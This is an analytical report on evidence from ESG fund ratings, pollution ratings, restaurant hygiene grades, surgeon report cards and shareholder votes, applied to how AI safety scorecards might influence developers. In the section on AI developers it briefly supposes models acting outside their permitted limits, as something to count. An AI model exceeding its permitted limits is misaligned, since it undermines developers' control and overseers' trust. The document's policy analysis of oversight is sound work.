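On 1 March 2016 Morningstar began publishing sustainability ratings of one to five globes for more than 20,000 mutual funds, which together held over $8 trillion. It averaged the ESG scores of each fund's holdings and compared the result with those of other funds of the same type. The top 10% got five globes and the bottom 10% got one.

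All the underlying information was already public, but an ordinary saver would have needed considerable effort to assemble it. The ratings' launch made sustainability easy to see without changing the funds themselves, so *Do Investors Value Sustainability?* (Hartzmark and Sussman, 2019) could separate the effect of the rating from the effect of what it measured.

Hartzmark and Sussman tracked money flowing into and out of the funds for nine months before the launch and eleven months after it. Before the launch, flows were similar for the funds that would later get one globe and those that would get five. Afterwards, the one-globe funds lost about 6% of their size and the five-globe funds gained about 4%. Hartzmark and Sussman estimate outflows of $12 billion to $15 billion and inflows of $24 billion to $32 billion. Broccardo and colleagues cite the low end of each range.

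Investors reacted mainly to the pictures of globes. Most seem to have ignored each fund's exact percentile, which Morningstar published in smaller type. Funds with two, three or four globes had much the same flows, but funds just below the five-globe cut-off took in less money each month than nearly identical funds just above it. The difference was about 0.6% of a fund's size. In June 2016, for instance, the top 26 of 265 emerging-market funds got five globes, and the fund ranked 27th did not. If investors read AI safety scorecards the same way, an F could matter a good deal and the difference between a C and a C+ very little.

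Many savers probably didn't know what the rating measured. It covers social matters and governance as well as the environment, but when Hartzmark and Sussman asked 482 people online what "sustainability" meant, 79% included the environment and no other answer reached 50%. In a separate experiment, business students and online workers expected funds with more globes to earn more and carry less risk. Five-globe funds showed no sign of earning higher returns over the eleven months.

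The study shows little about the companies whose shares the funds owned, because Morningstar had removed the funds' names from the data and the researchers couldn't link them to their holdings. It also covered only eleven months, during which Morningstar was advertising the ratings. Hartzmark and Sussman expect the flows to weaken once savers have moved to the funds they prefer.

Investors may ordinarily pay much less attention to ratings than they do during a launch. *Do Retail Investors Care About ESG Ratings?* (2025) surveyed 2,025 private investors in Germany. About two in three said they owned sustainable share funds, but only 6% actively used ESG ratings in their decisions. In a choice experiment that showed them ratings, higher ratings led them to invest more in sustainable funds. Someone has to show investors the rating when they choose, and no fund website or brokerage app is required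 to show an AI safety grade.

### Share prices and what companies did next

*The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2023) traces the effects of a change in a company's rating through to the company's conduct. It uses ESG ratings from MSCI, a large financial data firm that grades companies from CCC to AAA against others in their industry. The sample covers 3,665 listed American companies and 4,679 rating changes between 2013 and 2020. ESG raters often disagree, but of the five the study tested, only MSCI's ratings helped explain which shares American ESG funds held.

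Those funds did respond, but slowly. Two years after a downgrade they owned 13.1% less of the company than before, and two years after an upgrade they owned 17.1% more. Berg and colleagues take the slow pace as a sign that fund managers were trading to stay within their funds' rules, since managers who had learned something new about a company's profits would have traded at once.

The ESG funds in the study held $71 billion in September 2020, but they owned only about 0.03% of a typical company. A 13.1% cut would reduce that stake to about 0.026%. Yet by the study's estimate, shares of downgraded companies returned 2.37% less over the next year than they otherwise would have, and upgrades had a weaker positive effect. Such small sales seem unlikely to explain this alone. Other investors may also follow MSCI, or some downgrades may have coincided with bad news that would have lowered the price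 anyway. The method assumes that downgraded companies would otherwise have kept pace with the rest.

A downgrade may also come some time after the change in conduct that warrants it, or not at all. In a new working paper described by MIT Sloan (2026), Berg and others reconstruct MSCI's scoring and conclude that review committees may sacrifice some accuracy to keep ratings stable, because changing portfolios is expensive for investors.

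If the whole price effect is real and lasting, a 2.37% fall in the share price of a company that pays a constant dividend forever raises the return its investors require from an assumed 8% a year to about 8.2%. This increase is roughly forty times Berk and van Binsbergen's baseline estimate for divestment, but it still seems too small to change what companies build. Berg and colleagues found no significant effect of upgrades or downgrades on capital spending over the following two years.

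They also looked for changes in how companies managed environmental, social and governance matters, and found them only in governance, which improved after a downgrade and slipped after an upgrade. Berg and colleagues speculate that governance reforms cost less and cause less controversy. This fits the earlier calculation that modest financial rewards lead companies to make the cheapest improvements first. But their measure of governance is itself an MSCI score, so the study can't show that boards became better at supervising managers. Part of the pattern may also come from scores returning to their usual level after an unusually high or low reading.

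Investors seem to react faster to accidents than to ratings. The University of Geneva's *The Impact of Negative ESG News on Firms' Long-Term Performance* summarizes research in which financial analysts cut their profit forecasts after incidents, mainly because they expected lower sales. Investors can learn something about future sales from an oil spill, while a rating often repackages information they could already find. Companies may react more to incidents too. Berg and colleagues cite a study by Gantchev, Giannetti and Li in which companies in many countries improved their environmental and social practices after bad press. A scorecard that uncovered a concealed accident at an AI developer would probably have more effect than one that summarized published policies.

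### Polluters that got a rating for the first time

Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, studied environmental ratings by KLD Research & Analytics, an early specialist in rating companies for socially minded investors. They used an expansion in KLD's coverage, which led to many companies being rated. Because the expansion prompted these ratings, the companies' recent conduct is less likely to explain both the rating and what followed.

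*Shamed and Able*, the 2007 version, covers more than 650 American companies. Those that received poor ratings went on to improve their environmental performance more than the others did. The improvement was greatest among companies that had cheap ways to improve. Companies in highly regulated industries were also more likely to improve, according to a summary of *How firms respond to being rated*.

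A rating may change a company's conduct even when the rating isn't bad. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) also used KLD's ratings, but measured the pounds of toxic chemicals that companies released each year. According to Chicago Booth, they examined both companies that KLD added between 2001 and 2004 and companies that remained unrated. Being rated prompted companies to cut emissions, whatever rating they received. Unrated companies also changed their behavior as KLD rated more of their peers, perhaps because their managers expected to be rated next. This happened only in highly regulated industries.

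Regulation appears in both studies and may account for some of the ratings' effect. A chemical company with a poor environmental rating might fear inspections or stricter laws, in which case the rating worked partly by making government action seem more likely. An AI developer with an F has less reason to fear this, since the rules on dangerous capabilities are newer and less extensive than those on toxic waste. Ratings of AI developers might become more effective as regulation grows, which would make private ratings more a supplement to the law than a replacement for it.

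KLD's ratings were a mixed measure of pollution, which makes these results less reassuring. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that the "concerns" KLD recorded summarized past environmental performance fairly well, and that companies with more of them had slightly more pollution and violations in later years. The "strengths", which KLD recorded separately, did not accurately predict either. KLD also failed to make the best use of public data. A rater's criticism deserves more trust than its praise, though even fairly crude ratings can apparently prompt improvement.

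Good ratings may even make companies perform worse. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) summarizes research on KLD's first ratings in the early 1990s, which found that a favorable rating led companies to let their performance slip. Governance scores in Berg and colleagues' study also fell after upgrades. A company that already looks good may see no benefit in further effort. The makers of an AI scorecard can guard against this by leaving room at the top of the scale, as the July 2026 AI Safety Index did when it gave its top-ranked company a C+.

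### Why dearer money can make a polluter dirtier

Many sustainable investors try to lower the cost of capital for clean ("green") companies and raise it for dirty ("brown") ones. *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) tests whether this makes either group pollute less. It defines a company's impact elasticity as the change in its environmental impact when its cost of capital changes. Green companies barely improved when their cost of capital fell, while brown companies became considerably dirtier when theirs rose.

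A simple explanation is that cleaner equipment costs money now and pays off later, if at all. A company short of cash will put off the purchase and keep the old plant running.

This result matters because brown companies emit so much. Suppose, using invented figures, that a cement maker emits a million tons of carbon dioxide a year and a software company emits 5,000. A 1% rise in the cement maker's emissions adds 10,000 tons, twice what the software company could save by eliminating its own. Hartzmark and Shue criticize investors for judging companies by percentage reductions, which rewards companies that are already clean for trivial cuts. A brown company that makes a small, difficult reduction usually remains excluded from sustainable funds, so it gains little.

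Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that divestment barely changes the cost of capital. If they are right, divestment does little good or harm by raising that cost. The danger is greater when lenders charge a heavily indebted company much more to borrow.

Investors in AI could repeat the mistake by refusing to fund any developer with a poor safety grade. This could exclude the developer with the most capable models, even if a partial improvement there reduced risk more than a perfect record at a small competitor would. But AI risk has no unit of measurement equivalent to tons of carbon dioxide, so investors who wanted to reward the largest absolute reduction in risk would not know how to calculate it.

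### Restaurant hygiene cards in Los Angeles

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene grade on a card in the window. Inspectors already scored kitchens, but they could not punish a restaurant for violations if it scored above 60, and diners could not see most of what the inspectors saw. Choices reports that only 25% of the city's restaurants had the equivalent of an A before the cards were introduced.

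*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that after restaurants began displaying hygiene grade cards, inspection scores rose and customers became more sensitive to hygiene. Hospitalizations for food poisoning also fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. Customers switching to cleaner restaurants did not fully explain the drop, which implied that kitchens had become cleaner. The study became a standard example of effective disclosure because it seemed to connect letter grades to human health.

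*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data, added illnesses that doctors must report, and found that the 20% reduction did not hold up. Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before the cards were introduced. In 1998 food poisoning fell sharply across the region, including in counties that had not changed their grading. When Ho and colleagues ran the same test on those counties as a check, they found the same apparent effect.

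In a hypothetical example, a county normally has 50 hospital cases of food poisoning a year, and an outbreak adds another 50 in the year before the county introduces grade cards. The next year has no outbreak, so cases fall by half. A researcher who compares the county with a distant one that had no outbreak will credit the cards with the drop, even if no restaurant has cleaned anything.

In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended the original conclusion. They still find that hospital cases in Los Angeles fell compared with the rest of California, but report that the fall is pronounced only against central and northern California and is insignificant against the rest of Southern California. The southern counties look like the fairer comparison because they had been through the same outbreak. But that comparison would hide a real benefit if the cards had also improved kitchens in those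 counties, for example in restaurant chains. On balance, the health effect is unproven, and it would be a mistake to cite the 20% figure as an established benefit of grading.

Ho and colleagues could not rule out that the cards affected health. A few outbreaks account for the vast majority of hospital cases, so the number of cases varies widely from year to year regardless of what restaurants do. Statistical tests designed to avoid false positives lacked the power to detect even a substantial benefit.

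The exchange was about hospital data, so the findings on customers and inspection scores still stand. Later work supports the finding on customers. *Digitizing Disclosure* studied San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores on the review site Yelp and found that showing the scores reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent warning for the worst restaurants reduced these intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to receive a second one.

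Higher scores are weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens than they seem, because they depend on an inspector's judgment. The Transparency Policy Project notes some evidence that inspectors grew more lenient over time, and cites research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. Inspectors may be reluctant to give a restaurant a B when they know it will drive customers away.

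### Heart surgeons and their sickest patients

Hospital report cards are the clearest warning about publishing outcomes. In December 1990 New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around blocked arteries. It later added rates for individual surgeons, and Pennsylvania began publishing similar figures in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients had been. But surgeons usually know more about a patient than any database contains, so they can improve a published rate by declining patients who are sicker than their records suggest.

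Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 people a year. Eighty have a 1% risk of dying and 20 have a 10% risk, so on average 2.8 die. If the surgeon turns away ten of the high-risk patients, an average of 1.8 out of 90 die, and the death rate on the surgeon's published report card falls from 2.8% to 2%. But if those ten patients have a 20% risk of dying without surgery, an average of two of them die instead of one, and total deaths rise from 2.8 to 3.8.

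*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) looked for this behavior in 1987–1994 records from Medicare, the American public insurance program for the elderly. It compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. Surgeons choose who has the operation, so data on those patients alone would have been misleading. The study therefore also tracked outcomes for about 1.77 million elderly patients admitted with heart attacks, whether or not they had surgery, because hospitals can't easily select these patients.

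Surgeons in the two states shifted toward healthier patients. Bypass patients' level of illness, measured by their hospital use in the previous year, fell by about 4–5% relative to other states, but there was no such fall among heart attack patients in general. Heart attack patients became more likely to have a bypass, by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points on a base of 13.1%, and healthier patients accounted for the whole increase. Sicker patients received fewer angioplasties, a less invasive way to open an artery. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

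Sicker patients did worse as a result. Their rate of return to hospital with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, on a base of 9.4%, and more of them had another heart attack. Their death rate within a year also rose by about 0.8 percentage points in one version of the analysis, but did not rise significantly in the other. Healthier patients gained little from their extra operations. Spending rose too, though not significantly when the comparison included only neighboring states.

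When the same researchers looked only at people who had bypass surgery, they found that the death rate fell by about one percentage point. Earlier studies had made that comparison and credited the report cards with better care. Dranove and colleagues attribute the drop to healthier patients being chosen for surgery.

The report cards had one clear benefit. More of the severely ill heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues treat as likely to be better. They also warn against reading their results too negatively. They observed at most the first four years, after which hospitals might have invested in better care or weak surgeons might have stopped operating. They suggest grading hospitals on everyone who arrives with a given illness, which would leave less room for choosing patients.

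AI scorecards could apply the same remedy by covering every model above some level of capability, including those the company uses only internally, much as a report card can count every heart attack patient. A scorecard limited to the models a developer has released, or to the tests it has chosen to publish, resembles a report card that counts only the patients a surgeon agreed to operate on. Outsiders would need access to the company's records to know that the list of models was complete.

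### What carries over to AI developers

Phillip Leslie, who co-wrote the restaurant study, doubted that its lessons would apply everywhere. He told Stanford GSB (2005) that some health insurance customers want low cost and others want high quality, so a standard grade would mean different things to them. He also expected insurers to adjust their behavior to the grading criteria, even poor ones. Both problems apply to AI developers, whose customers include both students and militaries.

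Each of the main findings depended on conditions that AI developers meet only in part.

| Finding elsewhere | What it depended on | Position of AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Savers moved money toward funds with five globes | Thousands of funds that savers could swap at little cost | Few leading developers, some of them private |
| Poorly rated polluters improved more | Cheap improvements and, probably, strict regulators | Some cheap measures available; lighter regulation |
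| Diners avoided restaurants with low hygiene scores | The diner bears the risk, and inspectors can enter the kitchen | Customers bear little of the catastrophic risk; scorecards rely heavily on what developers disclose |
| Surgeons avoided patients who might spoil their record | Surgeons could influence which cases counted | Developers decide which tests to run and publish |

The finding about surgeons applies most easily to other settings, because the behavior requires only that the rated party has some choice over what gets counted and cares about the rating.

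The small number of developers makes it hard to learn whether a safety rating works. Berg and colleagues had thousands of rating changes to study, but the July 2026 AI Safety Index graded only nine companies. Chatterji and Toffel could use the gradual spread of KLD's ratings, but a scorecard that grades nearly all the leading developers on the same day leaves no similar unrated company for comparison. Any developer left out can also respond to its rivals' grades, as the unrated polluters seem to have done.

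A rating's effect is much harder to measure when the harms are rare and very large. If each of nine developers had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a rating halved it to 0.5%, the chance of no catastrophe over ten years would be about 40% without the rating and about 64% with it. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the rating had worked, even though it had halved the risk. Food poisoning sends people in California to hospital every year, yet after two decades researchers still could not agree about the effect of restaurant grade cards.

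Researchers will therefore have to study things that happen more often, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised, how quickly it fixed known weaknesses, or how often its models acted outside their permitted limits. These measures are closer to real outcomes than a grade is. But they can mislead, because nobody knows how closely minor failures track the chance of a catastrophe, and a developer that looks harder for failures will find more of them.

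AI also changes faster than the industries in these studies. American ESG funds took up to two years to adjust to a new rating, and New York's report cards described the previous year's surgeries. Such delays are tolerable when a surgeon's skill or a factory's equipment changes slowly. An AI developer can replace its leading model several times in two years, so investors could still be reacting to a grade for models the company no longer sells.

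## Voting records: proxy advisers and shareholder proposals on AI

Investors rarely explain why they sell shares, but their votes leave a public record. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed two days after its annual meeting in May, gives the vote count on all twelve questions. Counts like these show how closely investors follow ISS and Glass Lewis, and what shareholders have asked of AI developers.

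### How a proposal reaches the ballot

A shareholder who wants a vote sends the company a proposal under Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. The company may leave the proposal off the ballot if, for example, it arrived late, the company has already done what the shareholder asks, or it concerns "ordinary business", the day-to-day decisions that belong to managers. Shareholders withdraw other proposals because the company offers a concession. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott, 2026) finds that about half of the year's environmental and social proposals came to a vote, while shareholders withdrew a quarter and companies excluded 18%.

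A company that wanted to leave a shareholder proposal off its ballot used to ask SEC staff whether they objected, and most companies followed the answer. On 17 November 2025 the staff stopped reviewing most such requests. *Proxies in Uncharted Waters* (Frank and Parikh, 2026) explains that a company must still notify the SEC and the shareholder at least 80 days before it files its ballot materials, but now decides for itself whether it has a reasonable basis for the exclusion. A shareholder who disagrees can sue, and six did so in 2026, with mixed results.

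The change made a difference at Amazon, although companies as a whole did not exclude a larger share of proposals than before. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals. SEC staff agreed that it could exclude five, shareholders withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot. Westcott reports that one of the seven concerned responsible AI. The SOC Investment Group, a coalition of unions, urged investors to oppose the directors responsible for the exclusions, but ISS backed those directors and the protest had little effect.

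Two other changes make it harder for small shareholders to campaign. Since January 2026 the SEC has objected when shareholders with less than $5 million of a company's stock file public notices urging others to vote a certain way. Texas now lets companies incorporated there limit proposals to shareholders who own at least $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares, whichever is less (Westcott, 2026, *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Preview*).

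Shareholders have also filed fewer proposals. By the end of June 2024, they had submitted 605 environmental and social proposals to American companies for that year. Two years later, the figure was 275, according to *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (Mishra, 2026). Mishra suggests several reasons, including the political climate, years of falling support and a shift to private negotiation.

### From a recommendation to a vote

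An adviser's analysts apply written guidelines to each company's filings. For some questions, such as executive pay, they may use a numerical screen to choose which companies to examine more closely. For others they judge each case separately. In 2026 ISS changed its policy on climate, diversity, human rights and political spending proposals from general support to case-by-case judgment. Westcott thinks the new wording only describes what ISS was already doing. Most of the climate proposals that ISS backed that year were mild, such as a request that a company disclose its emissions. Advisers would probably look more favorably on an AI safety proposal seeking information than on one prescribing how the company runs its tests.

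ISS advises more than 1,500 institutional clients, which vote at 50,000 meetings around the world, according to *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* (2026). A fund that owns shares in 4,000 companies, each with ten questions on its ballot, has 40,000 votes to cast in a year, most of them within a few months.

Some funds read the adviser's research and make up their own minds. Others write their own policy and pay the adviser to apply it. A third group adopts the adviser's standard policy and lets the adviser's system fill in the ballots. Under this last arrangement, which critics call robo-voting, nobody at the fund has to look at a ballot item before the vote is cast.

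Automatic voting can favor managers too. In 2026 the oil company Exxon Mobil began letting small investors sign up to have their shares always voted as the board recommends. Westcott says the program contributed to management's good results that year, though it brought in only about 3% of outstanding shares.

### How many votes an adviser moves

Proposals that ISS opposes get far fewer votes than those it supports, but this gap overstates its influence. Suppose ISS opposes the pay plans of ten companies that gave their chief executives huge bonuses while the share price collapsed, and those plans average 65% support while plans elsewhere average 95%. Some shareholders would have voted against the ten plans without ISS's advice because of the bonuses and the share price, so the 30-point gap combines their own judgment with the effect of the recommendation.

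Malenko and Shen (2018) found a way to separate the two. In 2010 and 2011, ISS examined a company's executive pay in depth only if its total shareholder return (share price gain plus dividends) was below the industry median over both one year and three years. Companies just below that cutoff differed from those just above it mainly by luck, but the chance that ISS would oppose their pay plans was 25%, compared with 10% for those just above.

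Shareholder support fell at the same line. Using a method called regression discontinuity, Malenko and Shen divide the fall in support by the jump in the chance of a negative recommendation, which was 15 percentage points. They conclude that a negative recommendation reduced support by 25 percentage points, which implies that average support fell by about 3.75 points at the line (15% of 25).

*The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko, 2016) checked whether something else about the line could explain the result. Support did not fall at the line in 2012, when ISS no longer used the rule, or in votes on directors, to which the rule had never applied. Executive pay was also similar on both sides. These are good reasons to believe the estimate, but the paper warns against assuming that it holds for other kinds of proposal, for companies far from the line or for later years.

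*The Power of Proxy Advisors* (Choi, Fisch and Kahan, 2010) gives a much lower estimate. It examines uncontested director elections, in which no rival candidates stand. After adjusting for facts about the company and the director that investors care about anyway, it estimates that an ISS recommendation shifts 6% to 10% of the votes. Other commentators had put the figure as high as a third. Of the four advisers in the study, only ISS and Glass Lewis seemed to have a meaningful effect.

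Investors may be more willing to reject a pay plan than a director, which could explain part of the difference. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Malenko and Shen cite work by Bach and Metzger that also puts the effect of ISS on director votes at 25%. The methods differ too. Choi and colleagues think much of ISS's influence comes from gathering facts that its clients consider important. If investors learn those facts from ISS, adjusting for them removes some of its real influence from the estimate. The cut-off gives a cleaner answer to a narrower question, and it covers years when regular votes on pay were new to most American companies. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two, and it may vary a lot between kinds of vote.

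ISS's influence on votes varies between investors. Larcker and Tayan (2024) cite research in which ISS opposition was associated with a 51% difference in support among institutions and a 2% difference among individual investors. Malenko and Shen found the strongest effect at companies where institutions owned many of the shares but each held little, since a fund with a small stake has little reason to do its own research. ISS opposition should therefore affect votes less at an AI developer with many individual shareholders than at an ordinary large company.

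An adviser can also change what a company does before anyone votes. Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal (2013) found that a significant number of American companies changed their pay plans before their first compulsory pay votes in 2011 to suit the advisers' known preferences. Opposition can also have an effect without winning the vote. Malenko and Shen cite a British study in which about 80% of the companies that met substantial opposition on pay removed the practices shareholders disliked, and boards tend to see anything above 20% as substantial.

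This is some of the best evidence that an outside judgment can change a company's conduct through its investors. But the companies changed pay contracts, which a board can redraft quickly. Effective pressure from a rater can also push companies in the wrong direction. Share prices reacted negatively to the American changes, which suggests that investors thought the advisers' preferences were bad for the companies.

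### Did ISS lose influence in 2026?

Two reviews of the 2026 season disagree. *Staying Alive* (Carter, Carlock and colleagues, 2026) compared votes at large American companies in the S&P 500 index by ISS's recommendation.

| Type of vote | Share that ISS backed or opposed, 2026 | Gap in support, 2025 | Gap in support, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive pay | Opposed 8.3% | 26 points | 28 points |
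| Social proposals | Backed 13% | 18 points | 24 points |
| Environmental proposals | Backed 2 of 34 | None backed | 30 points |
| Governance proposals | Backed 66% | 35 points | 23 points |
| Uncontested directors | Opposed 3% | 13.3 points | 12.6 points |

Carter and colleagues, of the consulting firm Teneo, conclude that the proxy adviser ISS has not lost influence. Westcott, whose figures cover a wider range of companies, says its influence is receding. Pay plans that ISS opposed won 74% support on average in the first half of 2026, up from 72.6% a year earlier.

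These are raw gaps, so they can't settle the matter. An adviser that opposes only the worst pay plans will see a wider gap even if fewer investors follow its advice, because those plans would have received little support anyway. ISS did become more selective on pay, but it became less selective on governance proposals, where the gap narrowed, as one would expect from selection alone.

### What shareholders have asked AI companies

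Mishra counts 18 AI proposals that shareholders filed at major American companies by the end of June 2026. Thirteen reached the ballot, and support averaged 7.8%, down from 10.4% a year earlier. The table groups the main requests at five large developers and users of AI. The ISS recommendations are for 2026 and come from Westcott, and a dash means she gives none. Glass Lewis reviewed the votes at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta but did not list its own recommendations.

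| Request | Support | ISS advice, 2026 | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on or assess the risks of AI misinformation | Microsoft, December 2023: 21%; Alphabet, 2024: 17.6%; Alphabet, 2026: 9.3% | Against | Microsoft later published a report on responsible AI; Alphabet said its AI principles already covered the risk |
| Publish a transparency report on the use of AI | Apple, February 2024: 37.5% | — | Opposed the proposal |
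| Report on the data used to train and run AI | Alphabet, 2025: 12.4%; 2026: 12.3%. Meta, 2025: 9.9%; 2026: 10.2% | For | Alphabet said its existing oversight was comprehensive |
| Explain how climate targets can survive the growth of data centers | Amazon, 2025: 20.1%; 2026: 18.4%. Alphabet, 2026: 7.4%. Meta, 2026: 6.9% | — | All three said they already disclosed enough |
| Make the board's audit committee responsible for AI | Alphabet, 2026: 3.7% | Against | Pointed to a risk committee it had created in October 2025 |
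| Report on gaps in the oversight of customers' data | Alphabet, 2026: 6.0% | Against | Said its privacy framework was sufficient |
| Assess the data-protection risks of chatbots | Meta, 2026: 6.6% | — | The proposal failed |
| Responsible AI | Amazon, 2026: no vote | — | Excluded it from the ballot |

None of these requests concerned catastrophic risk, and neither did any other shareholder proposal on the 2026 ballots at Alphabet and Meta, which had ten each. Investors there could not vote on whether the company should test its models for dangerous capabilities, follow its own safety framework or explain a poor grade on a safety scorecard. Low support for AI proposals therefore can't show how investors would vote on proposals about catastrophic risk.

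The highest vote in the table is the 37.5% at Apple, reported in Sustainable Investor's *AI Proposals Ask Tech Giants to Go Beyond Platitudes*. Votes were generally higher in 2024 than in later years. Glass Lewis found that average support for AI proposals across Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. ISS backed 43% of environmental and social proposals in 2024, but only 10% in 2025 and 13% in 2026.

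The timing suggests that ISS contributed to the fall in support, but the proposals also changed. One at Alphabet asked for a report on bias in generative AI against religious and political views. It won 0.46% of the vote, according to *Report on risks of discrimination in generative AI*, an entry in a database kept by PRI, a network of investors. A few proposals like that can lower the average even if no investor changes their mind.

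At Alphabet in 2026, the one AI proposal that ISS is known to have backed received the most support of the AI proposals. It came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that rarely wins much support, and it received more than similar proposals from the left that ISS opposed. This is consistent with ISS influencing votes, but ISS and investors may both have thought it was the better proposal.

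Norway's sovereign wealth fund backed the proposal on customers' data, which grew out of concern that governments could use Google's products for surveillance. Before the meeting, Fortune's *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (2026) reported that investors expected to lose but hoped the pressure would lead to a serious review. Despite the fund's support, the proposal, which ISS opposed, won only 6% of the vote.

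### Whether the companies changed anything

Most boards replied that they were already doing enough. In 2024 Meta called the report on AI misinformation unnecessary and pointed to its "five pillars of Responsible AI" (Fortune, 2024). In 2026 Alphabet, Amazon and Meta answered the climate proposals by citing their existing disclosures (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Microsoft may be an exception. In December 2023, a shareholder proposal there on AI misinformation won 21% of the vote, and by the time the campaigners refiled it in July 2024, the company had issued its first Responsible AI Transparency Report. Open MIC, one of the groups behind the proposal, describes the report as encouraging on its page *Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation*. But the timing alone doesn't show that the vote led to the report.

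The evidence that a shareholder proposal led Alphabet to create its risk committee is weaker. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, describes the proposal on AI oversight as the only one that could be said to have moved the company, and says it did so before the vote. Alphabet created the committee eight months before that vote, then cited it as a reason to reject the proposal. The committee had met once by the time of the analysis. An earlier request to give a board committee responsibility for AI had won 7.4% of the vote, according to PRI. The board may have had that request in mind, or it may have wanted a risk committee for other reasons.

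Frank and Parikh report that the share of S&P 500 companies explicitly naming AI as a matter for board oversight rose from 3.2% in 2023 to more than 20% in 2025. Investors' interest may have encouraged this, but so may the spread of AI itself. Adding a sentence to an annual filing is also about the least a company can do in response to outside pressure.

The shareholders who clearly got results in 2026 wanted companies to adopt AI faster. Westcott reports that the hedge fund Starboard Value pressed the travel site TripAdvisor to speed up its use of AI and won four of the ten seats on its board. Another fund, Irenic Capital, made similar demands of the social media company Snap, which announced in April that it would lay off 16% of its full-time staff and use more AI. Neither company is a leading AI developer, and Snap might have made these changes without the pressure. But shareholders who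 expect a profit will spend far more on a campaign than those who want a report, and greater shareholder power would strengthen both groups.

### Counting the votes at Meta

Mark Zuckerberg holds Meta shares that carry ten votes each, which give him 60.8% of the voting power by Glass Lewis' count, so the official result of a vote is a poor measure of what other investors think.

Support for a proposal among shareholders other than the founder can be estimated from the overall result and the founder's share of the votes. If a founder holds 61% of the votes and opposes a proposal, the other shareholders hold 39%. If the proposal receives 15% support overall, about 38% of their votes (15/39) were in favor.

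That calculation assumes that everybody votes. Many small investors don't, while Zuckerberg casts all his votes, so his share of the votes cast is larger than 61%. The proposal on AI data received 503.7 million votes in favor and 4,446.9 million against. *Meta AGM Results* (2026) removes the 3,418.9 million votes that Zuckerberg controlled, assuming that he opposed every shareholder proposal. This leaves about 1,028 million votes against, so the proposal had 32.9% support among the remaining votes (503.7 million of 1,531.8 million). The simpler calculation gives 26%.

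| Shareholder proposal at Meta, May 2026 | Votes for (millions) | Votes against (millions) | Official support | Support without Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | 1,312.7 | 3,647.7 | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Report on AI data use | 503.7 | 4,446.9 | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Report on climate commitments | 342.6 | 4,612.5 | 6.9% | 22.3% |
| Data-protection assessment of chatbots | 327.5 | 4,629.4 | 6.6% | 21.3% |
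| Report on tying executive pay to child safety | 169.2 | 4,777.0 | 3.4% | 11.1% |

Zuckerberg cast about 69% of the votes on these questions, so a proposal he opposed could win at most 31%. The 26.5% for equal voting rights was therefore about 85% of the votes cast by everyone else. An adviser can do little to change the official result at such a company. Even if ISS could move a quarter of the outside votes, the result would change by less than eight points. Elon Musk also has a voting majority at SpaceX, as do the co-founders at Anthropic.

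But the AI proposals would have failed even without Zuckerberg's votes. About two-thirds of the outside votes went against the most popular one, although ISS supported it. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about 53% of the voting power. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that, excluding all the ten-vote shares, the same request won 37.6% of the vote there and a proposal for equal voting rights won 95.9%. Outside investors were much more willing to oppose the founders on shareholder rights than on AI.

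They had come closer in 2024. Open MIC says that 53.6% of Meta's independent shareholders and 45.7% of Alphabet's voted for that year's proposals on AI misinformation. Open MIC is a campaign group, but its Alphabet figure is plausible given the official result of 17.6%. If the Meta figure is right, most of Meta's independent shareholders wanted a report on AI risk, and the company was free to ignore them.

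The child-safety proposal did worst of the five, although its supporters made a financial case. Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026) warned of a possible European fine of up to 6% of Meta's worldwide turnover, or as much as $12 billion by its estimate. It also said that at least 15 countries had passed or were advancing limits on children's use of social media. Nearly nine in ten outside votes still went against the proposal. Some investors may have believed the warning but thought executive pay was the wrong remedy, or trusted regulators to deal with the problem, so a lopsided vote is poor evidence that investors consider a company's products safe.

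### A scorecard that led to a vote

Racial justice campaigners have already tried using a scorecard to choose which companies to target. As You Sow, an American group that files many shareholder proposals, publishes a Racial Justice Scorecard of public companies. In 2026 it asked four companies to report on their diversity policies, apparently because of their low scores, according to Westcott's preview. The proposals averaged 6.2% support at the two companies where Westcott reports a vote, Coca-Cola and Pilgrim's Pride.

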